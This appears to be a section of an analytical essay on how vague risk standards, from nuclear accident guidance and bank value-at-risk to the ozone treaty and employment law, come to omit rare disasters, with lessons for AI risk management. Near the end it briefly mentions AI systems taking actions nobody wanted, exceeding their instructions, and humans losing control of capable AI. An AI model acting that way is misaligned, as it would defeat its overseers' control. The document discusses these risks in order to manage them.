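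In 1978 a review group reported that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that their margins of error were greatly understated. Regulators therefore had reason to think that Class 9 accidents mattered most and to doubt anyone's estimate of how rare they were, but the standard practice stayed the same.

The NRC's staff made a few exceptions. One was for floating nuclear plants, because a molten core could fall into the water underneath. The staff examined meltdowns at sea because the consequences might be worse, not because they thought a meltdown was more likely there than on land. That was a sensible reason, but it undermined the original argument, because if a low probability justified leaving out meltdowns on land, it should also have justified leaving them out at sea.

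On 28 March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A few draft environmental statements published after the accident still followed the old practice and noted that they had not taken the accident into account. That September, in their order on the floating plants, the commissioners asked for advice on updating the guidance, according to an NRC staff paper. In May 1980 they voted three to two to withdraw the 1971 text, and the minority dissented only in part. Environmental statements now had to cover accidents that could melt the core, discuss the probability and consequences of a release, and identify the main uncertainties.

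The commissioners wrote that the new reviews, which again covered the disaster, would probably reach similar conclusions about risk, and that the change was not in itself a reason to reopen earlier cases. Two of them, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, objected to including those statements, but a majority supported them.

The AEC stated this omission openly, so vague wording did not cause it. Critics had a definite sentence to attack, as critics of NIST's exclusion of "speculative" risks did in 2024, but those who objected in 1971 still lost for eight years. Vagueness did play a smaller part. One of the NRC's four reasons for withdrawing the text was that its definition of Class 9 was not precise enough to use in policy. Although the class had a number, it was what Star calls a residual category. The AEC had defined it only as anything worse than the design allowed for, so it included both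 a failure slightly beyond that limit and a complete meltdown.

No detailed study existed in 1971, which partly excuses the AEC's decision that year, but missing data does not excuse the same practice in 1976. Incentives may also have contributed, because the AEC promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it and so had a motive to keep alarming accidents out of documents that the public read. But the practice continued for another five years at the NRC, which Congress had made only a regulator. By then, three-page assessments had also become standard.

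### What value-at-risk left out

A bank's traders, managers and regulators want different things from a measure of risk. Value-at-risk, or VaR, gave them one number to share. It is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, for example, 99 days out of 100. Suppose a portfolio is worth $100 million, and its daily returns average zero with a standard deviation of 1%. If the returns follow the bell-shaped normal curve, only one day in 100 should be worse than 2.33 standard deviations below the average:

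VaR = 2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million

A bank should expect to lose more than its one-day 99% value at risk (VaR) on two or three trading days a year. VaR doesn't measure how much more. A portfolio that loses $3 million on its worst days can have the same VaR as one that loses $80 million.

In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), a speech given during the financial crisis, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, described how the use of value at risk (VaR) spread. He explained that banks took it up after the stock market crash of October 1987. In 1989 JP Morgan's chairman asked for a single report on how much the bank could lose if the next day was relatively bad. The bank later published its method, and from 1997 American and international regulators included VaR in their own rules.

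Banks also used stress tests, in which they estimated their losses in an imagined crisis. The tests were supposed to cover the extreme events that VaR missed. They became popular after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998.

In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The portfolio above would lose $25 million on each of those days. On a normal curve, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen only once in about 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. Haldane explained the repeated extreme moves by saying that the model was wrong.

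The models needed large amounts of data, and banks took it from a recent, unusually calm period. Haldane compared the decade before the crisis with much longer British records. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

| Measure | 1998–2007 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in GDP | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Retail price inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Growth in earnings | 0.5 | 6.4 |
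| Monthly change in share prices | 4.1 | 4.1 |

By standard deviation, share prices were no calmer in the recent decade than over the long record, but that measure mostly reflects ordinary months. Kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur, was only 3.8 for the recent decade, compared with 62.3 for the long record. Someone who used the recent decade to price insurance in mid-2007 against share prices falling by half would have charged nearly 90% too little.

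Haldane called one cause "disaster myopia". As a crisis recedes into the past, people judge another less and less likely, until they treat the probability as zero. He included officials in this criticism. British regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. In the 25 years to 2007, the largest fall in GDP was 1.4%, but over the full record a once-in-25-years fall averaged 3.8%.

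A bank's risk also depended on other banks, and no single bank could see the whole network, so even a bank that measured its own portfolio honestly could miss some of its risk. When Haldane's team recalculated the VaR of major British banks assuming that other banks were in trouble at the same time, the median rose by about 40%.

Haldane's other explanation was incentives. He described a stress-testing seminar that the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority held for banks a few years before the crisis. Officials asked why the banks routinely tested only very modest shocks. One banker replied that staff had "absolutely no incentive" to test severe shocks and report the results to their bosses, because in a shock that severe they would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. The officials were aghast, but Haldane conceded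 that events had proved the banker right.

The Bank of England later asked banks to run a scenario much like the crisis they were already in. Some said the test would take months, because they normally ran such tests only once a year for the regulator. Haldane called the tests "regulatory camouflage" and concluded that banks had used them to manage regulation rather than risk.

VaR has an exact formula that leaves out the size of the worst losses, so ambiguity explains very little of that omission. Stress tests were looser because nobody had fixed how severe the stress should be. Banks supplied their own scenarios, much as a company supplies its own risk tolerance under NIST's framework. This vagueness allowed them to leave out severe scenarios, and they chose mild ones because they feared for their bonuses and expected a rescue.

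Missing data is a poor excuse for the banks. Haldane's share price series began in 1693, so they could have consulted a much longer record. Credit derivatives had existed for only a few years, and a risk manager might reasonably have doubted that the South Sea Bubble of 1720 was much of a guide to them. That doubt was a reason to widen the margin of error, but the banks narrowed it.

The evidence about incentives is weaker than the evidence about data because it rests mainly on one unnamed banker's remark, and Haldane did not count how many banks thought the same way. But he was admitting that his own side had been wrong, which makes his account more believable than one from an official who only blamed banks.

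The losses of 2007 and 2008 brought extreme events back into discussion. In a survey of 500 risk managers in October 2008, 92% intended to review their practices. Haldane wanted officials to write extreme scenarios that all banks would run regularly, so that no bank could choose a mild one. The tests would also trace how one bank's response, such as selling assets in a hurry, would hurt the others. Banks would publish the results, and executives would have to explain how they planned to respond. None of this required traders and regulators to agree on how likely a crash was.

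### Can an organisation have one appetite for risk?

In the same year, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, criticised a wider set of practices called enterprise risk management. These practices bring all of an organisation's risks into one process and try to keep them within its "risk appetite", which is close to what NIST calls risk tolerance. Power (2009) argues in *The risk management of nothing* that the security this provides at best holds only in some circumstances, and at worst is an illusion.

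Power doubts that an organisation has a single risk appetite. Eight to Late's review *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), which quotes the paper at length, gives the example of sales and audit staff, who rarely want to take the same risks. A single figure for the whole company hides that difference. Power would prefer companies to treat risk appetite as something that people with different values keep negotiating. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants did something similar when they made their disagreement explicit without resolving it, but a company also has to act.

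Power's second complaint is that risk frameworks of this kind leave staff little time to imagine how things might go badly wrong. The frameworks come from accounting, so companies tend to carry them out through detailed controls, each with its own paperwork. This work is heavy, but Power suggests that it also serves as a "defence against anxiety", since imagining disasters is uncomfortable. Controls within one company also can't represent its connections to others, which is the same problem Haldane found among banks.

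On this account, conscientious people can overlook a disaster because they are busy with something else, even when nobody has an interest in hiding it and everybody understands the policy. Power recommends learning from business continuity management, in which specialists from different departments work out how to keep an organisation running after a disaster. Like the carmaker that imagines 40 million stopped vehicles, they start by assuming the disaster has happened, so they don't need to agree on its probability.

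Power's argument is mainly conceptual. He does not measure how much time controls take up or compare companies with many controls to companies with few. Fieldwork inside companies offers a partial check on his argument.

### A map that lost extreme events

In *The dynamics of (dis)integrated risk management*, Arena, Arnaboldi and Palermo used the idea of boundary objects to study two large companies in Italy, drawing on interviews and documents from 2004 to 2011. The first, which they call Alpha, sold electricity and gas, had about 3,000 employees, and wanted one process to cover every risk to its objectives.

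Alpha's risk office gave its 25 departments and business units a common list of about 80 kinds of risk, and the annual review went like this:

1. A contact person in each unit helped its managers fill in a spreadsheet for each risk, with its likelihood, its impact and how well the unit controlled it.
2. The managers matched each risk to a category on the common list.
3. Each unit put its top seven or eight risks on a map. The vertical axis combined likelihood and impact into one "level of risk", and the horizontal axis showed the level of control.
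4. The risk office grouped similar risks from different units and drew maps for the whole company.

In 2010 the office received around 200 spreadsheets and reduced them to 17 risks on the map for Alpha's business plan. The common forms let the office combine information from people who ran power plants, negotiated contracts or handled legal affairs, and let Alpha publish its main risks in its annual reports. According to one senior manager, only the risks in the top right quadrant of a unit's map went to the executive committee.

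Alpha's list of risks included extreme events, but they were hard to pick out on the map. Because one axis combined likelihood and impact, a rare disaster looked much like a moderately likely event that would do moderate harm. The manager in charge of the process told the researchers that "from this map we tend to lose sight of extreme risks". He said each plant dealt with them through its own safety procedures, which he described as fairly advanced.

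So these risks had not dropped out of Alpha altogether. A plant's own engineers are probably the best people to prevent an explosion there. But they can't spend another division's budget on safety, and they may not know that a second plant has the same fault. The executive committee could deal with both problems, but its map was a poor guide to them.

Other managers found the map dull because they learned little from it. One said people already discussed the top risks all day at the coffee machine. A shared chart that mostly confirms what everybody knows is still useful for an annual report, but it does little to protect against a risk nobody has been discussing.

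Alpha's case fits Star's account of standardised forms better than it fits an explanation based on ambiguity. The forms made information easier to pass on by removing some of it. The spreadsheets recorded impact and likelihood separately, and the map then merged them. Arena and colleagues do not report that anyone wanted to hide extreme events. Alpha could have fixed much of the problem by sending the executive committee a separate list of the most severe risks, however unlikely.

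### Talking about risk instead

The second company, which Arena and colleagues call Omega, was the Italian subsidiary of an international engineering group and had about 2,500 employees. It took nearly the opposite approach, letting its business units use different tools provided that they treated a risk as anything that might make profits differ from the forecast. Managers met at least every quarter to discuss what could go wrong or unexpectedly well. One said that listening to others sometimes made a seemingly minor problem look significant.

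These meetings had some of what Power wanted, because people from different departments could change each other's minds. But the meetings were about profit, usually over the coming year. One person who ran the process said that a risk should normally go into the budget forecast if its probability was above 75%, or above 50% if its impact was significant. Managers used their judgement in applying these thresholds, but a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance was far below both.

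Omega's guidelines also explicitly left out internal controls and compliance with the law. The parent company then pleaded guilty to breaking anti-corruption laws to win contracts, and in the reorganisation it put risk management, internal controls and compliance under one department. Arena and colleagues do not claim that the guidelines caused the bribery, and one Italian subsidiary's guidelines can't have been the main problem, since the offences took place in several countries. But here too, the omitted subjects were brought back into risk management after a public failure, although the guidelines had made the omission clear.

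The new system also had drawbacks. Standard questionnaires replaced the meetings, partly because the company wanted a record that auditors could follow. The finance manager who had overseen the old process said all that remained of it was a blank sheet in a monthly report, where managers could explain why profits had changed. He no longer had staff in the business units to follow up on what they wrote.

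Arena and colleagues conclude that both designs tended to undermine themselves. Alpha's strict forms left out risks that did not fit them, and Omega's flexible conversations left too little visible evidence of how it managed risk. A study of two companies can't establish how common this is. But Omega's case suggests that more discussion might not solve Alpha's problem, because people can talk freely about risk every quarter and still discuss only profits.

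### Why people like risk charts

In *Performing risk and the project*, Jordan, Jørgensen and Mitterhofer (2013) studied risk maps on projects that several organisations ran together in the Norwegian oil industry. According to Arena and colleagues' summary, the maps' format helped to mediate between the participants' different concerns and point their work in the same direction. This is the useful side of a boundary object, and it is easy to underrate. Organisations that can't coordinate their work on an oil project may create dangers that a risk map would not have shown.

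The same researchers later asked why risk matrices are popular in so many fields. Matrices are still used despite Cox's criticism of their arithmetic, and Jordan, Mitterhofer and Jørgensen (2018) argue in *The interdiscursive appeal of risk matrices* that their appeal has little to do with exact measurement. A matrix uses symbols and analogies that people already understand to make a complicated process that they may not understand look simple and manageable. An accountant and a drilling engineer can both see that a risk has moved out of the red corner and feel reassured, without knowing whether they interpret the change the same way.

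Ambiguity does seem to matter here. The symbols in a risk matrix let people share a feeling of control as well as information, and someone who points out that the chart can't represent a rare disaster threatens that feeling. A mathematically better chart might therefore not replace a worse one that is easier to recognise. These are interpretations of how people promote and discuss matrices, so we can't tell from them how often a reassuring chart has led to a bad decision.

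*The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies* comes closest to showing that disagreement itself can get a risk removed from consideration. It followed a "mega-project", a very large construction or investment project, over a long period. The project used a best-practice framework, and consultants helped decide which uncertainties counted as risks. The study calls the accepted uncertainties "pure risks" and those excluded after disagreement "impure risks". An uncertainty could therefore be excluded because it was controversial, however large it was. If a company treated AI risks this way, loss of control would be an obvious candidate for exclusion, since informed people disagree about it so much.

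### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) lists several ways AI differs from other fields. AI changes quickly, while the technology in a nuclear power plant does not, so the article argues that slow-moving industries are a poor source of techniques. Many AI risks involve an adversary, such as a criminal or a system that takes actions nobody wanted. The risks range from harmful images to biological weapons, and some of the worst harm would fall on society rather than on the company responsible.

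These differences make the nuclear case less useful as a source of methods. An NRC engineer could spend years calculating how a particular reactor might fail, while an AI company may replace its model within months. But the AEC let a claim of low probability stand for years without analysis. People can make that mistake with any technology, and they have less time to discover it when the technology changes quickly.

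AI Frontiers recommends that AI companies copy a practice from finance, where each type of risk is assigned to one person and these people meet regularly as a committee. This is a good way to keep any risk from going unassigned, but Haldane's account suggests that it isn't enough. The banks had risk managers before 2007, but they lost influence to the people taking the risks when profits were high and danger seemed remote. The same could easily happen at an AI company with a popular product.

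Missing data is a much better excuse for AI companies than it was for the banks. Engineers in 1971 knew that a reactor core could melt, and bankers had centuries of crashes to study. Nobody has a record of how often people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. A regulator could order every bank to test itself against a 3.8% fall in GDP, but it would have more trouble writing a standard loss-of-control scenario that AI developers accepted as realistic.

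These cases are also a biased sample. Investigators study a standard after an accident, and researchers publish when they find a gap between what a framework is meant to do and what it does. A standard that accounted for a rare disaster for 50 years would attract less attention. The cases therefore show ways in which a shared standard can overlook a rare disaster, but not how often this happens.

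In nuclear power, banking and Omega's parent company, an event that people survived forced the change. Three Mile Island was especially useful because it damaged the reactor badly but released little radiation. The Hugging Face break-in may have done something similar for AI, since OpenAI introduced much stricter monitoring afterwards. But people can learn this way only if a small failure comes before a large one and resembles it closely enough for them to recognise the danger.

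## When does a vague standard become strict, and when does it stay on paper?

A vague standard can become strict without waiting for a disaster. Governments began with an ozone treaty that required almost nothing specific, then agreed to cut the chemicals destroying the ozone layer before the worst of the feared damage had happened. The climate convention also gained an exact goal, but countries are on course to miss it. American employers responded to an ambiguous civil rights law largely with paperwork.

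### From "appropriate measures" to a phase-out

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) required governments to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to harm the ozone layer, but it did not mandate cuts to any chemical.

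The negotiators had tried to agree on cuts and failed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted everyone else to do so. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its own manufacturers could meet easily. The phrase "appropriate measures" allowed both sides to sign. The convention also committed them to joint research. UNEP's *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* shows that it included an article on adopting protocols, which are further agreements with more specific duties.

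Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. In the *Montreal Protocol* (1987), governments agreed to halve industrial countries' use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss, and its preamble described the controls as precautionary.

The protocol also gave governments a common way to count. They multiply the weight of each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, then add up the results for each group of chemicals. CFC-11 has a rating of 1 and CFC-113 a rating of 0.8, so for a country that uses 1,000 tonnes of the first and 500 tonnes of the second:

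Total = (1,000 × 1) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400 weighted tonnes

To halve its total of 1,400 weighted tonnes, the country had to get down to 700, but it could choose which of the two chemicals to cut first. A government that cared about skin cancer and one that only wanted to keep its export markets could use the same calculation.

Article 6 of the protocol required governments to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. The first result was the London adjustments (1990), in which governments used the scientific and technical reviews to agree to end the use of CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries. Tighter limits on a chemical the protocol already covers bind every member without new ratification, but adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

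The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a shared fund. In 2022 the protocol's scientific advisers projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

The convention's vague duty therefore let governments postpone a dispute without losing sight of the risk. It's harder to show that the vagueness helped. The Antarctic discovery might have forced governments to act even if they had signed nothing in 1985. Industry's position also changed, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

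### A limit for the world, but not for each country

The 1992 UN climate convention had a similar design. Governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not say how much warming was dangerous. *Boundary Objects*, Lahn's chapter on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describes how governments later turned that word into a temperature limit. The European Union adopted a limit of 2°C in 1996, and the UN negotiations adopted it in 2010. The 2015 Paris Agreement added 1.5°C as a more ambitious aim.

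People still disagreed about the basis for the 2°C limit and whether it was safe. The EU regarded it as a scientific finding, while scientists mostly regarded it as a political choice, and some thought it had too little scientific basis. The IPCC never endorsed any temperature as the point where warming becomes dangerous. Developing countries and activists who considered 2°C unsafe asked for a lower limit rather than rejecting the idea of one.

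A temperature goal is much more exact than "dangerous", because anyone can check temperature records to see whether the world has stayed below it. But it doesn't specify what any one country has to do. In 2007 the IPCC published a box of figures for the emission cuts that developed countries, as a group, would need to make to limit warming to 2°C. Negotiators in Bali used this "Bali Box" as a common basis for discussing fair shares. Then the scientists behind it published figures for developing countries. Lahn reports that critics attacked the numbers as unfair, in the negotiations and in scientific journals, and that the box lost its authority.

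People had agreed on the figures when these covered only some of those who would have to pay. More precision exposed the disagreement, and the parties had no way to resolve it. The Paris Agreement avoided the problem by letting each country set its own contribution and requiring a new one every five years. A country, like an organisation using NIST's framework, can follow the procedure correctly and still choose a target that its neighbours consider reckless.

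Governments have only partly followed the text. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were over 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from the 3°C to 3.5°C it expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would have brought some of that progress without any agreement.

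### One range, several meanings

Climate scientists also shared an estimate of climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put it at 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and colleagues (1998) found in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* that assessments had kept the same range for two decades, although climate science had changed dramatically.

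The scientists managed this partly by changing what the range meant. According to Lahn, modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare one computer model with another. When they had to explain their results to governments, sensitivity became shorthand for how much warming to expect. The IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, presented the range as a key message at the first conference of the climate convention's members, in Berlin in 1995. Governments' interest then gave scientists a new reason to treat sensitivity as a property of the real climate and to try to measure it.

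Van der Sluijs and colleagues argue that the stable numbers held these social worlds together because each group could interpret them in its own way. They describe an implicit "social contract" in which modellers and policy specialists tolerated these differences in interpretation. Policymakers got a figure that didn't change with every new model, and scientists could keep revising the ideas behind it.

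The range covered a large disagreement, though. If *S* is the climate sensitivity and *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, the eventual warming since pre-industrial times, when the concentration was about 280, is roughly:

Warming = *S* × log₂(*C* / 280)

The equation can be turned round to find the concentration that would eventually cause 2°C of warming, ignoring other gases.

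| Climate sensitivity | Concentration that leads to 2°C |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 706 parts per million |
| 2.5°C | 488 |
| 4.0°C | 396 |
| 4.5°C | 381 |

The concentration is now about 425 parts per million. Two people could accept both the old range and the 2°C goal and still disagree about whether it can rise much further or is already too high.

The range has since narrowed. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. In 2020 an international team combined three kinds of evidence: measurements of atmospheric processes, the warming of the past century and a half, and the climates of the distant past. They calculated a likely range of 2.6°C to 3.9°C, or 2.3°C to 4.5°C when they cautiously allowed for things they might have missed. The main gain was at the low end, as the title of Carbon Brief's *Why low-end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out* suggests.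 In 2021 the IPCC adopted 2.5°C to 4°C. The shared range had kept the question open for four decades, and scientists could narrow it because they had several independent kinds of evidence.

The range may also have drawn attention away from the worst outcomes. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus fixed expected outcomes in policymakers' minds and might exclude or play down more extreme possibilities. The IPCC's 2013 report called the range "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, which left up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lay outside it. An official who took the top of the range, 4.5°C, as the worst case would have overlooked the more dangerous values above it, which the report did discuss.

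Van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010) argue in *Beyond Consensus* that the search for consensus gave too little exposure to scientific and political dissent, and that it hindered a full political debate about climate in the Netherlands. But a more open debate might also have given well-funded opponents of climate policy more chances to delay it, so it is hard to know whether the Dutch would have done better.

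For the 2°C goal, the dispute over climate sensitivity mattered less than it appears from the table. The oceans delay much of the warming, and newer measures link warming directly to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. By those measures, countries have to limit future emissions strongly whether the sensitivity is high or low. People who disagreed about the sensitivity could therefore have agreed on strong limits, which would have been what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. They failed to agree mostly because of the cost and the question of who should pay it.

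### How employers decided what civil rights law required

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define discrimination. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying how employers responded to this ambiguity.

In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman traced the personnel practices of 52 organisations, using event-history analysis to estimate what made an organisation more likely to adopt a practice at a given time. The civil rights laws of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of staff by managers look illegitimate, and employers responded by expanding formal protections such as grievance procedures, which the laws did not require.

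A 1992 article by Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to study how they created equal opportunity offices and rules. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises its explanation, organisations get to decide what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, when it regulates procedures, and when its enforcement is weak. They then copy whatever seems to work, so if one employer's complaints office survives a legal challenge, others set up their own.

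*The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) found much the same in 279 organisations, which created departments for personnel, discrimination, safety and benefits in response to new federal laws. Over time, middle managers stopped connecting these departments with the law and justified them as good for business. That justification could protect a department if the government eased enforcement, but it also gave managers a reason to judge the department by what it did for the company.

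A theme of Edelman's later book, *Working Law* (2016), is symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt policies and set up offices without changing the conduct a law is about. But a policy can be symbolic and still change conduct. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews earlier studies and reports that goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers when somebody held the organisation to them, while diversity training and networking programmes did little.

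Outside inspection also made a difference. Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, surveyed more than 800 workplaces and matched the answers to staffing figures the workplaces had reported to the government between 1971 and 2002. They compared the share of white women, black women and black men in management before and after discrimination lawsuits and compliance reviews. In a compliance review, federal officials examined a government contractor's hiring and promotion, asked for changes, and could bar the company from further contracts.

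Reviews and lawsuits both helped all three groups. Reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects, and the benefits of 1970s reviews lasted into the 1990s, probably because they changed how employers routinely hired and promoted people. But reviews that began in the 1980s, after the Reagan administration had loosened regulation, had weaker effects that faded sooner.

Weaker enforcement explains that decline better than the possibility that employers had already made the easiest improvements. If they had, lawsuits should have become less effective too, but their effect was more stable. The vagueness of the law cannot explain the decline, because the rules stayed much the same.

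### When paperwork became evidence

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' policies, meaning that they took a policy as a sign of non-discrimination without seriously examining whether it was adequate. Judges could have made the law stricter by examining whether the policies worked. The study covered a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how judges treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure.

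In one New York case, a woman accused her supervisor of harassment. Her employer's policy told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". By contrast, a Mississippi court examined how a power company applied its rule against employing relatives. It found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman who had been refused promotion.

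District court judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but found it in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s.

Krieger and colleagues then used the same sample to see who won. After they controlled for other features of the case, each policy a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee with a 43% chance otherwise, that is a drop to about 20%. Deference was almost as bad for employees as a finding that the policy was adequate, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many policies as they examined and approved.

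A judge might decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't rule this out, but they give two reasons to doubt that it fully explains the link between mentioning a policy and ruling for the employer. The link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked for a ruling without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour.

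In employment law, employers decided for themselves what a vague standard required, and courts came to accept their version. Over time, the standard became easier to meet. Something similar could happen with AI. A Texas law passed in 2025 gives some protection to companies that find their own violations through internal review, if they also substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. A judge who only checked that a company had the right documents would repeat the employment courts' mistake.

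### What an environmental certificate shows

ISO 14001, first published in 1996, is roughly the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. An organisation sets its own environmental objectives, assigns responsibilities, monitors its progress, and can pay an outside auditor to certify the system. The standard requires a commitment to prevent pollution and obey the law, but it contains no emission limits, so a clean factory and a heavily polluting one can both be certified.

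There is some evidence that certification helps. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared over 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. Better-run factories might be more likely to apply, so the researchers adjusted for each facility's record and its decision to seek certification. These adjustments make the result more convincing, but they can't remove every difference.

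Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that compliance was often ceremonial. Some staff treated the environmental management system as paperwork for the auditor, with little connection to their daily work.

Both findings could be true. If a quarter of certified factories cut their emissions by 20% and the rest changed nothing, the average would fall by 5%, and a visitor to nine of them could easily find that most had only produced documents. The facilities in the American study were also major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act, and government inspectors were already watching them, which gave managers a reason to use the system as intended. The result may not apply to a certificate in a field with no inspectors.

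### Which conditions separate the cases?

Five conditions might explain why some vague standards tightened and others did not.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Civil rights law | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | Yes, with a limit for each country | Yes for the world, but countries set their own shares | Staff numbers, but no agreed measure of discrimination | Each site chooses its own |
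| Scheduled revision | At least every four years | New national targets every five years | No | ISO reviews the text, and auditors return regularly |
| Outside enforcer | Other countries, through trade restrictions | None that can impose a target | Courts and federal inspectors, of varying strength | An auditor whom the site pays |
| Organised advocates | Yes | Yes, against strong opposition | Yes | Few |
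| Affordable remedy | For most uses, after substitutes arrived | Expensive for decades, now often cheaper | Policies are cheap, but fairer promotion takes more work | Varies by site |
| Result | Phase-out of CFCs | Exact goal, insufficient cuts | Many policies, uneven change | Some lower emissions, some ceremony |

The four cases cover at most four of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no conditions, and all were chosen because their outcomes are well known. They can show that a condition is not enough by itself, or that a standard became strict without it, but they can't prove which conditions matter most.

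Climate negotiators had an agreed measure almost from the start, but it was clearly not enough to make their standard strict. They used "global warming potentials", which convert other greenhouse gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. This measure was good enough for a carbon market. Lahn notes that scientists considered it a debatable simplification, because the result depends heavily on the number of years over which they compare the gases, while policymakers treated it as a fact. The ozone protocol also set a limit for each country, so a government could not meet its obligations by pointing to a global total.

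Even an imperfect measure can help an individual organisation. Kalev and Dobbin review a study in which employers who set numerical goals for hiring women and minorities increased their numbers, although they never reached the goals. A company that set a limit on how often its AI systems exceeded their instructions might improve in the same way, even if the limit was partly arbitrary.

Scheduled reviews also don't explain why the ozone and climate agreements turned out differently, since both have them. The difference is that ozone reviews led to cuts that bound every member, while a country reviewing its climate target under the Paris Agreement can decide to do very little more. A fixed review date at least prevents a provisional text from lasting by default, as the nuclear regulators' unfinished accident guidance did for more than eight years.

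The case for an outside enforcer is stronger, because results in American employment changed when enforcement changed, even though the law stayed much the same. But an enforcer can overlook the same problems as the organisation it oversees. American judges had ample power over employers and used it to approve policies they had not examined, and nuclear regulators themselves decided that nobody had to discuss the worst accidents.

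Advocates and scientific agreement were less decisive than many people expected. The civil rights movement was among the best organised in American history, and employers still found ways to comply on paper. Scientific agreement about climate change did not prevent the Copenhagen climate conference from failing in 2009, and it left countries free to disagree about fairness and money. Jasanoff writes in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge* that people had long assumed scientific agreement would make environmental action easier, so climate change should have been a fairly easy case by the turn of the century.

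The affordability of remedies is the explanation that best fits the ozone and climate cases. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the replacements, whereas nearly every industry burned fossil fuels. But strict rules also help make remedies affordable, because a company has more reason to invest in a substitute once it knows the old product will be illegal.

Whether a standard leads to a real remedy also depends on how much easier it is to appear to have one. An employer can write an equal opportunity policy in an afternoon, and a judge may accept it as evidence of compliance. A government that has promised to halve its use of CFCs can't comply just by opening an ozone office, because it has to report a figure that other governments can compare with production and trade records, although smugglers did sell CFCs in the 1990s.
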